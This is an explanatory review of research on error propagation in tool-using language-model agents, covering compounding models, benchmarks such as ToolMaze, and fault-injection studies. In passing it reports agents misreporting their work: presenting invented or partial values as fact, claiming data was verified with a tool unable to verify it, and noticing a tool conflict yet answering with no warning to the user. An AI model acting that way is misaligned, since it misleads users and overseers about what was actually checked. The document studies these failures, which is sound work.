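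A small extension of the product rule shows why the share of correcting steps can matter more than the length of the chain. Let $q$ again be the probability that a step introduces an error into a correct chain, and let $c$ be the probability that a step brings a wrong chain back to a correct state. After $n$ steps, the probability that the current result is wrong is

$$P_n(\text{wrong}) = \frac{q}{q+c}\left[1 - (1-q-c)^n\right]$$

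If each step introduces an error with probability $q = 0.05$ and no errors are corrected, the result is wrong with probability 40% after ten steps and 99% after a hundred. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, the probability is 16% after ten steps and 17% after a hundred. It levels off because corrections come to balance new errors.

This balance holds only if every error remains correctable. Wang and colleagues use a similar model with a third state, irreversible failure, for cases such as a payment that the agent cannot take back. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken while an error remains uncorrected has a 5% chance of making it irreversible. Raising the chance of recovery per step from 0 to 25% raises the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

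Errors can also multiply when one result feeds several calls. Suppose each wrong result feeds two later calls, and each of those has a 40% chance of going wrong because of it. Each wrong result then causes an average of 0.8 wrong results at the next stage, so the error tends to die out. If the chance is 60%, the average is 1.2, and the tenth stage has, on average, about six wrong results for each original one. The error tends to grow or fade depending on whether the average per stage is above or below 1.

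In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured attenuation in chains of language models that answered a question in turn. They gave each answer a hallucination score, which reflects how poorly reference facts support its claims. In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The ratio of the last score to the first, which they call the amplification factor, was 0.644, and values below 1 mean attenuation. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models lost some correct content too.

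*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a pipeline that handled financial figures. The probability that an error would escape rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. One likely reason is that the models had different access to evidence. In the experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, every model received the original question and all earlier answers. In the financial pipeline, each model received only its predecessor's text and could not consult the source documents. Most tools in a dependent pipeline have similarly limited access. For example, a translator receives a transcript but not the recording. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

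An early error has more steps in which to grow or fade. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came after a further 67% of the run. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how many early errors faded in successful ones.

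### A martingale analysis of tool calls

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, derived limits on how far total error can stray from its expected value. They compare the response at each call $t$ with the facts it should contain, and define its distortion as

$$\Delta_t = (1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\,d_{\text{meaning}}$$

The first term, $d_{\text{facts}}$, is the weighted share of facts that the response and the reference do not have in common. The second, $d_{\text{meaning}}$, is the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. Both terms run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The cumulative distortion $D(T)$ is the sum of the distortions of all $T$ calls.

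The main assumption is that the influence of each response fades. Take two runs that are identical up to some call and then differ. At the $k$th call after that point, for $k \geq 2$, their distortions may differ by at most

$$\alpha(\beta B)^{k-2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is at most 1 and describes how strongly responses react to a change, $\beta$ is the fraction of influence that remains after each call, and $B$ is the largest number of later queries that one response directly affects. The product $\beta B$ must be below 1, the same condition as in the branching example, where errors die out if each causes fewer than one new error on average.

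The proof follows the best prediction of $D(T)$ as each call finishes. Such a sequence of predictions is a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next prediction equals the current one. Because influence fades, one response can change the prediction by only a limited amount. A standard inequality then implies that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$D(T) - \mathbb{E}[D(T)] < \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta B}\right)\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\eta)}$$

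The deviation therefore grows with the square root of $T$, while expected distortion grows at most in proportion to $T$. Fan and colleagues conclude from this that errors cannot grow exponentially. In their experiments with three small language models, distortion rose by about 0.5 per call in chains of 10 to 60 calls.

The limit on expected growth follows from the measure, because no call can score more than 1 and so the total cannot exceed $T$, even if every answer is completely wrong. The limit on deviations is too loose to help with short chains. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.7$, $B = 1$ and 95% confidence, it allows a deviation of 33.5 over ten calls, although $D(10)$ cannot exceed 10. The allowed deviation exceeds the largest possible total until a chain has over 110 calls. The experiments therefore used a much narrower, calibrated limit.

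The assumption of fading influence fails when one wrong value makes every later step wrong. Suppose two runs are identical except that one has selected the wrong customer account. Every later call has a distortion of 1 in that run and 0 in the other. The difference stays at 1, but with $\beta = 0.7$ the assumption allows at most 0.7 at the third call and 0.49 at the fourth.

The square-root rule then fails too. If the first call selects the wrong account with probability 5%, a run of 100 calls is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its total distortion is either 0 or 100. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 22. Quadrupling the number of calls quadruples the standard deviation, whereas the square-root rule would only double it. The mean still grows linearly, but no run has a total distortion equal to it.

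The experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers chose $\beta$, the probability that each new query would build on earlier ones. In a test that corrupted tool outputs, the Mistral model's total distortion over 30 calls was 15.89, 15.93 and 15.96 at noise levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Fan and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the measure may have missed the corruption. The fact-extraction pattern in their published code does not capture numerals, so it would treat a 15 mg dose and a 50 mg dose as the same fact. They also report that raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduces distortion by 80%, but this changes the measure, not the agent's answers.

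One recommendation is to "re-ground" the agent about every nine steps by having it consult an authoritative source again. Nine is the number of steps it takes for an error's influence to fall below 5% if 70% remains after each step, since $0.7^8$ is about 0.058 and $0.7^9$ is about 0.040. The same calculation gives 5 steps if half the influence remains and 29 if 90% does, so the agent would check less often when errors last longer. How long an error takes to fade by itself is a poor basis for deciding when to check. For example, an agent should confirm a customer's identity before it acts on the account, whether that is the second step or the ninth.

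### Predicting propagation between agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026), Yu, Lu and colleagues measured how individual agents respond to errors instead of assuming a rate of decay. Their method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), applies to groups of language models that answer a question together by exchanging messages.

The researchers ran each group twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model compared the two runs and scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. It gave separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. REPA uses these scores to fit two matrices for each agent $v$:

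$$x_v^{\text{in}} \approx A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} \approx M_v x_v^{\text{in}}$$

The vector $f_v$ contains the changes in the source material and messages that reach the agent. $A_v$ describes how those changes combine in the agent's input, and $M_v$ how much of the input change carries over to its output. To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies these matrices along each path from the planted error and adds the results. With one score instead of four, an agent that passes on 50% of a change followed by one that passes on 80% would together pass on 40%. A second path that passes on 20% would bring the total to 60%.

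Yu and colleagues compared REPA with direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original one without using the steps between. They tested both on new questions with three Qwen models. The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured responses, which is 1 when their rankings agree perfectly, averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression. The average size of the prediction errors differed much less, at about 0.23 for REPA and 0.25 for direct regression. In a test of REPA across ten subject areas, the correlation averaged 0.81, but the average error in an area ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA is therefore better at identifying which arrangements are most vulnerable than at estimating how much of an error will reach the answer.

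The experiments also suggest that independent evidence is important. When every agent that read the shared input received the planted error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

The model that scored the changes for the main prediction test also received information about the planted errors, with instructions not to treat it as evidence. This information may have made the measured responses look more regular than they were. REPA also predicts changes in content, not the probability of a wrong answer.

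Yu and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, and the method may not transfer easily to them. REPA assumes that the output changes in proportion to the input, which is a reasonable approximation when an agent rewrites a message but not when it looks up a record in a database. One wrong digit in an account number may return an error message or another customer's complete record, depending on which digit is wrong.

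### How doubt is lost between steps

A step often has some signal that its result may be wrong, but the next step usually receives only the result, as when a speech recogniser returns only its top transcript. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such signals as they pass between components, including probabilities, disagreement between repeated answers, and scores from a checking model.

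The simplest way for a chain to lose information about uncertainty is for the next tool to have no input for it. A tool that accepts only a piece of text cannot accept a list of alternatives with their probabilities. Xia and colleagues point out that a single confidence score is easy to pass between components but gives little information about what is uncertain or why. A range of values or a detailed diagnosis gives more, but fewer components can use it. Designers therefore tend to reduce the information to one number or discard it, and a reviewer cannot recover it from the final answer.

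A signal can also survive but change its meaning. A translator may be almost certain that "50 mg" is the right translation of "fifty milligram". If the agent treats that as certainty about the dose, it has confused confidence in one step with confidence in the whole chain. Xia and colleagues call this object drift. If three independent steps are each right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time, even though the last step's reported confidence of 90% may be correct for that step. Xia and colleagues also describe role mismatch, in which a system uses a score to make a decision that the score cannot support. For example, a score that ranks search results may not be a sound basis for deciding whether any of them is good enough to act on.

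Even explicit errors can lose their warning as they pass along a chain. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in regular use whose summary counted checks with the status "fail" but not those with the status "error". When the checks themselves crashed, the summary reported that all the system's rules held. In another case, a daily report failed with a server error. Three steps each removed part of the cause from the error message, and the alert that reached a person contained nothing useful.

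Keeping track of how uncertain each result is helps an agent decide which ones to check. Suppose nine steps are each right with probability 99% and one is right with probability 55%. If the steps are independent, all ten are right with probability 50%. If the agent can ask the user to confirm one result and correct it if necessary, that probability rises to 91% when the agent knows which step is doubtful, but only to 55% on average when it picks a step at random.

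Xia and colleagues recommend that designers treat uncertainty as part of the interface between components, stating clearly what it refers to and which decisions it can support. This would not help with a wrong result that a step rated as certain, or with a stale price from a tool that doesn't measure its own reliability.

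## How often agents notice a plausible wrong result

How well a chain recovers from silent faults depends first on $d$, the probability that the agent detects one. Researchers estimate $d$ mainly by injecting faults. Measured rates for agents in the middle of a task range from about 10% to nearly 60%, depending on the type of fault and what researchers count as noticing.

### A broken calculator and a mistaken robot

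Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5. They gave each model 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator result they had altered by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification. Accuracy was as much as 47 points lower than when the same models worked without a calculator.

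A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini, which started at 86% and 93%, gained two or three points.

Sun and colleagues then made the task easier by asking the models only to accept or reject each result. Half the results were correct. Without a disclaimer or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini judged 92% correctly and Command-R 62%. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results too. The larger models rejected most wrong results even on problems they had failed to solve themselves, so a model can notice an error without knowing the right answer.

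The second setting was ALFRED, a simulation of a household robot. An object detector labels what the robot sees, and a planner chooses its next movement. If the detector labels a tomato as an apple, the planner acts on the wrong object. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 214 detector outputs and 490 planner outputs from actual runs, which contained naturally occurring errors. Their F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100, ranged from 40 to 69. The disclaimer changed these scores by between −2 and +6 points, a much smaller effect than it had on arithmetic.

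### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

In both settings, Sun and colleagues showed the model a tool's output directly. An agent usually has to notice a wrong value while doing something else, and Kraishan measured how often that happens. Kraishan used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services include a file system, a trading account and travel booking. A typical task had five user requests.

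In each trial, software between the agent and its tools either left the results unchanged or injected one of four faults. Three of them produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that seemed to have been renamed. The fourth altered a result but kept its format, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Calls after the fault worked normally.

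Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning variant, which deliberates at length before it acts, and an "instruct" variant, which does not. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694. In the rest, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

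| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials overall. The rates for the three kinds of error are within a percentage point of one another, even though the kinds call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

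The 58.8% for plausible wrong values overstates how often agents detected the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded normally. If they raise such unrelated concerns equally often when a value is wrong, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the trials in which they would not have raised a concern anyway. The 58.8% is also imprecise because there were so few tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 71%.

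A language model coded the trials from one tool call, the result, and what the agent said next, without being told whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan also coded 100 trials by hand. The coding first used three categories: no reaction, acknowledging a problem, and noticing something odd but explaining it away. Agreement between Kraishan and the model was poor, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Merging the categories into a yes-or-no question raised kappa to 0.69, and the two agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials both had coded. That is good enough to support a gap of 32 points between explicit and silent faults, but it is weaker support for differences of a few points. An agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counted as not noticing.

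The table's last column shows recovery, which Kraishan measured by comparing the final state of the simulated services with the state the same model reached in a separate run without a fault. Agents vary from run to run, so two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for the other figures. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Wrong values hardly affected it, but this is weak reassurance because the fault changed what the agent read without changing the service's records. An agent could therefore tell the user a wrong balance and still pass.

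Noticing a fault had no clear effect on recovery either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those where they did not. These figures combine different types of fault, and a missing tool is easy to notice but hard to recover from. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Part of that difference arose because some models were better at both noticing and recovering, and it was no longer statistically significant after Kraishan adjusted for the model.

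### Results for newer models

Newer models still miss most silent errors. In the e-commerce benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, ten models took over a task after a wrong value had entered its history. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 34% of the silent errors, GPT-5.5 28%, Kimi-K3 26%, and the other seven between 21% and 25%. The models noticed 47% to 59% of explicit errors at the same points. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because of a stricter standard, which required an agent to identify the problem and act on it.

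In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often a wrong tool result ends up in the final answer. Across 14 models, this happened with 68% of plausible wrong answers from web search, 40% of false claims in another model's summary, and 36% of wrong results from an arithmetic program. They also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. The wrong search answer ended up in the final answer 49% of the time for Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, 52% for GPT-5.4, and 59% for Claude Sonnet 5.

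An agent may adopt a wrong search result because it has no better information, so Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that the models had answered correctly without a tool. When shown altered search results, the 14 models gave the wrong answer from those results on 56% of these questions, and the four stronger models did so on 33% to 40%. For instance, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing the altered results.

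The software around a model also affects how often an agent notices a wrong result. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents small data tables to analyse and altered the results of their calculations. With one agent framework, GPT-5.4-mini adopted the false result without comment or further checks in 79% of the runs in which it received one, compared with 52% and 55% with two others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17% to 26%, depending on the framework.

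### What an agent needs in order to notice

An agent needs some expectation of what a result should be in order to notice a wrong one that carries no error signal. That expectation can come from general knowledge. Sun and colleagues point out that a person who multiplies 120 by 131 expects a number in the tens of thousands that ends in zero. It can also come from the task, as when a user asks about one company and the tool returns another's stock symbol, or from earlier results, as in Kraishan's example of a list that has become shorter since the agent last saw it.

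In the web search experiment, models adopted wrong answers less often when the answers violated expectations. Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer with a plausible, invented or unrelated one. For the name of Germany's chancellor, these were a former chancellor, an invented name and the number 11. Across all questions, the 14 models adopted 68% of the plausible answers, 37% of the invented ones and 13% of the unrelated ones. Even 13% is a high rate for such an obvious error.

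Some errors look wrong only in context. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents noticed 34% of numbers moved into a neighbouring range, but only 12% of categories swapped for a similar one and 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. An agent would suspect the label "blockchain", for example, only if it connected the label with the user's habit of watching local football.

A check on the number itself can miss a swapped label. In one of Tao and Yin's examples, the tool reports the highest revenue correctly as $450,000 but attributes it to Store A instead of Store B. The amount is positive, realistic and present in the data, so it passes a range check. To catch the error, the agent has to check the row that links the store to the amount. Across the models and frameworks they compared, agents that received a swapped label adopted it without comment or a check in 55% of runs.

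Incomplete data can be just as hard to spot because every item in it is correct. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38% of runs with partial results, compared with 15% of runs in which the system denied access to a file. The best model, DeepSeek-V4, did so in 27% of runs with partial results.

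These comparisons involve different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also varied only what the tool returned at a given point. Runs ended in a confident wrong answer 35% of the time after a misleading partial result and 16% of the time after a message that the data was unavailable, so the returned content itself affected the rate of these errors.

Some silent faults leave no clue in the result, however carefully the agent reads it. A price from last week looks current if it has no date. A truncated list looks complete if the tool gives no total and the agent doesn't know how long the list should be. The wrong customer's record is convincing if the agent knows nothing else about the right customer. An incorrect dose of "fifty milligram" looks plausible because it is a normal dose of many drugs. The agent can catch these errors only by comparing the result with something else, such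 as a timestamp, a row count, the original text or a second source.

The second source also has to check the property that is in doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which an agent should have refused to report spatially implausible data as verified. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that does not assess spatial plausibility and then reported that the timestamps were verified and "in full alignment".

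Zhang and colleagues found that agents noticed 26% of errors introduced early in a workflow and 18% of those introduced in the middle, even though agents have more earlier results to compare with by then. They suggest that a wrong value stands out more in a short history. The comparison is tentative because only 26 of their 167 test cases had an error in the middle.

### Reasoning and instructions to check

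Across 450 matched pairs of trials, Kraishan found that reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct variants of the same models. The reasoning variants were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but recovery did not differ measurably. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. Only the Qwen3 result is robust, because the Claude difference depends on which statistical model is used and the DeepSeek difference could be chance. The figures combine explicit and silent faults.

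Two other studies, however, found that reasoning helped. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all runs. Among runs with partial data, they rose from 38% to 52%. Yang and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3-30B adopted 63% of plausible wrong search answers, while the ordinary version adopted 82%.

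The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kraishan counted what an agent said after a fault, while the other two studies looked at its final answer. A reasoning model that doubted a value and worked around it without saying so would count as a miss in Kraishan's study and a success in the others. The studies also used different models and tasks. For silent faults, the evidence from final answers is more relevant to users, and it favours reasoning.

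Kraishan also tested a simple remedy, a line in the prompt telling the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result is what it expected. In 480 further trials with the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the instruct version and 2.5 for the reasoning version, both within the range of chance. Detection of plausible wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

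Kraishan attributes the contrast with the 2024 disclaimer to a difference in task. Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, whereas these agents had to spot the anomaly while carrying out a plan. The wording may also matter, since Sun and colleagues told their models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked agents to compare results with expectations. The models given arithmetic problems could also do the sums themselves, but an agent that requests an account balance usually can't work it out another way.

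Later results suggest that instructions can help a little. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Adoption of wrong results fell from 40% to 30% for arithmetic, but only from 75% to 70% for search. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong search results to 68%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94% to 91%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent values. This reduced confident wrong answers after explicit errors. After partial results, when an agent may treat its data as complete and so have no reason to apply the instruction, the rate went from 38% to 40%.

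### When a tool result replaces a correct belief

Trusting a tool too much does the most harm when the agent would have been right without it. Liu, Song and colleagues studied this in *ToolGate* (2026) with Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that answers questions about images and can call tools such as object detectors and text readers. They asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%.

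Some of the harmful changes came from faulty tool results. In a sample of calls whose output another model could verify against the image, the tool was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right in 309 cases. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because two rounds of automatic annotation disagreed on whether the output was verifiable or correct for 35% of the sample.

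A report that directly contradicted the image had a much stronger effect. Liu and colleagues showed the model images of objects that were definitely present, together with a false report that a detector had found none. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the report was correct. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the average to only 0.461.

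The same deference also corrects mistakes, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, emphasise. They describe a change of belief in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Let $\eta$ be the model's log-odds for the correct answer before using a tool, $\nu$ the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and $\lambda$ the weight the model gives that evidence, from 0 to 1. The new log-odds are

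$$\rho = \eta + \lambda(\nu - \eta)$$

Suppose a tool's evidence supports the correct answer with probability 60%, and the model gives that evidence a weight of one half. A model that initially gave the correct answer a probability of 20% moves up to 38%, and one that started at 90% falls to 79%. The tool is equally good in both cases, but it helps only if the model started below 60%.

Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B, Qwen3.5-9B and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model answer difficult multiple-choice questions with Python or Wikipedia. When Qwen3-Coder's initial confidence in the right answer was stronger than the estimated support from the tool, 15.2% of the changes they examined turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the other group, which was about five times as large, only 0.5% did. The average probability of the right answer rose by 23 percentage points in that larger group,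 so tools helped overall.

Some of the damage would occur by chance, because a belief that starts high has more room to fall. To test for this, the changes in belief were randomly reassigned among questions of similar difficulty. The probability of the right answer then fell from above one half to below it in about 10% of the high-belief cases, compared with 15% in the real data. The effect remains but is smaller than the raw contrast suggests. An agent also can't apply the rule directly, because $\eta$ and $\nu$ refer to the correct answer, which it does not know.

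A model can go wrong even after a correct tool result, and checking the tool's output would not catch the error. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The right option accepted both 98,770 and an equivalent formula, and the model initially gave it a probability of 99%. After Python confirmed that the number and the formula were equal, the model switched to an option with only the number, again with 99% confidence, saying that a single value was more direct.

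Agents sometimes notice a conflict with a tool's result and use the result anyway. Yang and colleagues examined 355 runs in which the thinking version of Qwen3-30B adopted a wrong arithmetic result. The model's final reasoning mentioned a problem with the tool's output in 88% of these runs, although some of the remarks concerned only rounding or formatting. The reasoning contained the correct value in 73% of the runs. None of the 355 answers included a warning to the user.

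## What happens after the wrong result is accepted

Suppose an agent looks up a flight, receives the wrong arrival time, and then has to book a car for the traveller. If the car company is closed at that hour, the booking tool returns an error. If it is open, the booking goes through and the agent tells the traveller that a car will be waiting. If the flight result also lacks the terminal, the agent may make one up. If a later tool returns the full itinerary, the agent may instead correct the time before it books anything.

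An error from the booking tool at least interrupts the run, but it points to the wrong step, because the booking tool worked properly. If the agent responds by trying other companies, it may find one that accepts the wrong time.

How a run ends depends heavily on the kind of fault. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents give confident wrong answers more often after partial results than after denied access. Their full breakdown of nine kinds of fault also shows how often agents reached the right answer or reported a failure.

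| Fault | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Access to a file denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

After a denial, the agent usually couldn't finish, but it usually said so. Partial results led to far more right answers. Some of those required no recovery, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output contained nothing for the fault to remove or alter.

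### ToolMaze

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find another way to finish a task after a tool fails. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools for areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task includes at least one tool that retrieves information and one that acts on it, for example by sending an email or booking a flight.

The 400 tasks fall equally into four levels of complexity. C1 tasks are chains of about five calls in which no tool has a substitute. In C2 tasks, the agent can replace a step with another tool or a short sequence of tools. C3 tasks offer two multi-tool sequences that do the same job. C4 tasks combine several such choices and take 11 calls on average. Zhu and colleagues listed every valid path through each graph before a language model wrote the user's request, so they could tell whether an agent had found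 a real alternative.

Each task runs without a fault and then with each of four faults. Each fault is either explicit, such as a "service unavailable" message, or silent, and either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent, affecting every call to that tool. An agent can overcome a transient fault by calling the tool again. If the fault is permanent, the agent must use a substitute or, in C1 tasks, stop and report the problem.

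A language model wrote the silent faults, which had to change values that later tools use and be detectable with common sense alone. Examples include a city at −50 °C, a confirmed booking with no booking number, and a record whose last update came before its creation. Zhang and colleagues would class some of these as explicit because the values are impossible, and such faults should be easier to notice than a plausible wrong price.

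ToolMaze reports three measures. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes, or correctly abandons when there is no way to finish. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent met the fault. It is the share in which the agent retried, switched or stopped as the fault required, whatever happened afterwards. The recovery cost measures wasted calls. If the agent needed at least $c^*$ calls after the fault and made $c$, a successful run costs

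$$1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

An agent that takes five calls where four would do gets a penalty of 0.2, and a failed run gets a penalty of 1. Runs that never reach the fault count as zero in the average, which makes weak agents look better than they are. Under permanent silent faults, Qwen3.5-35B averages 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.92, although Claude succeeds slightly more often.

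Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. Under both, the agent must get every fact from a tool and may not replace a result with its own knowledge. One of them, the failure-aware prompt, also includes a warning that tools may return unexpected data, and instructions to consider whether values are reasonable and to stop and explain if a required step cannot be completed. The table gives success rates for two of the models.

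| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure-aware | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro, failure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.00% | 76.25% | 71.25% | 68.75% |
| Explicit, transient | 49.00% | 75.50% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.00% | 39.50% | 30.00% | 42.50% |
| Silent, transient | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.00% | 25.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |

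The transient silent fault is the most revealing case because calling the same tool again would have returned the right value. With the standard prompt, Claude recovered in only 5% of the runs where it encountered this fault.

The failure-aware prompt helped Gemini most, raising its success under transient silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. It did not help MiniMax-M2.7, which went from 9.50% to 9.25%. Where the prompt helped, the gains were much larger than the effect of the reminder Kraishan tested, which left detection almost unchanged. ToolMaze's faults are easier to recognise, and its prompt also includes instructions for handling them.

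The failure-aware prompt helps partly because it allows the agent to give up. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and does not mention giving up, yet that is the only correct response in a C1 task with a permanent fault. For explicit faults of this kind, the failure-aware prompt raised Qwen3.6-27B's success from 1% to 27%. It is less clear how much the prompt hurts performance when tools work, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of whether the fault-free runs in the failure-aware columns used it. If they did, performance fell only slightly.

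Even with the failure-aware prompt, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of transient explicit faults but only about 28% of transient silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for explicit and about 18% for silent. This gap is smaller mainly because agents handle permanent faults badly even when they receive an error message. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used the same benchmark to test an automatic checker that attaches a warning to suspicious results.

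An agent benefits from a substitute tool only if it looks for one. Under permanent explicit faults, Claude with the standard prompt completed 6% of C1 tasks and 55% of C2 tasks, where it could switch to another tool. It completed 23% of C3 tasks and 24% of C4 tasks, where the alternatives are harder to work out. Under permanent silent faults, it completed between 3% and 8% of tasks at every level.

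### Does fault tolerance improve with scale?

Zhu and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the scores of six open-weight models, ranging from 27 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of model size. In these fits, each tenfold increase in size raised success on fault-free tasks by 17.85 percentage points and recovery from faults by 4.88 points. From the ratio of these slopes, they claim that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with scale than basic task success.

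The ratio depends on only six models, which differ in more than size. Two of them, both from the Qwen3.5 family, have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They completed 41.5% and 42.0% of fault-free tasks, and with the standard prompt both recovered from just under 30% of faults on average. A more than tenfold increase in size therefore made almost no difference to either score. The fitted slopes depend heavily on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are larger than the Qwen models but come from other developers and had different training. The data do support the narrower conclusion that models that are much better at ordinary tool use can be only slightly better at handling faults.

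### When later evidence repairs the damage

The 2026 study *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found far more recovery than ToolMaze did. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The study took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from there. All later tool calls returned unaltered results.

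Testing six types of replacement on three models produced 3,175 altered runs. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the graded runs. GPT-4.1's recovery rates ranged from 94% to 98%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 71% to 78%.

In 54.8% of graded runs, the agent gave the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. These silent recoveries made up more than 60% of all correct answers. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually didn't notice wrong evidence that was fluently written. A silent recovery gives the user the right answer, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty, so the next user may get a wrong one.

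One reason for the contrast with ToolMaze is that an agent answering HotpotQA questions may still find evidence that a result was wrong. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born, and a search returns the wrong director. The agent's next search may bring up that person's biography, which does not mention the film, or an article that names the right director. The model may also know the answer from its training, since HotpotQA uses public facts. In ToolMaze, a simulated thermometer reading or a booking number has no other source, and the prompt forbids the agent to rely on what it already knows.

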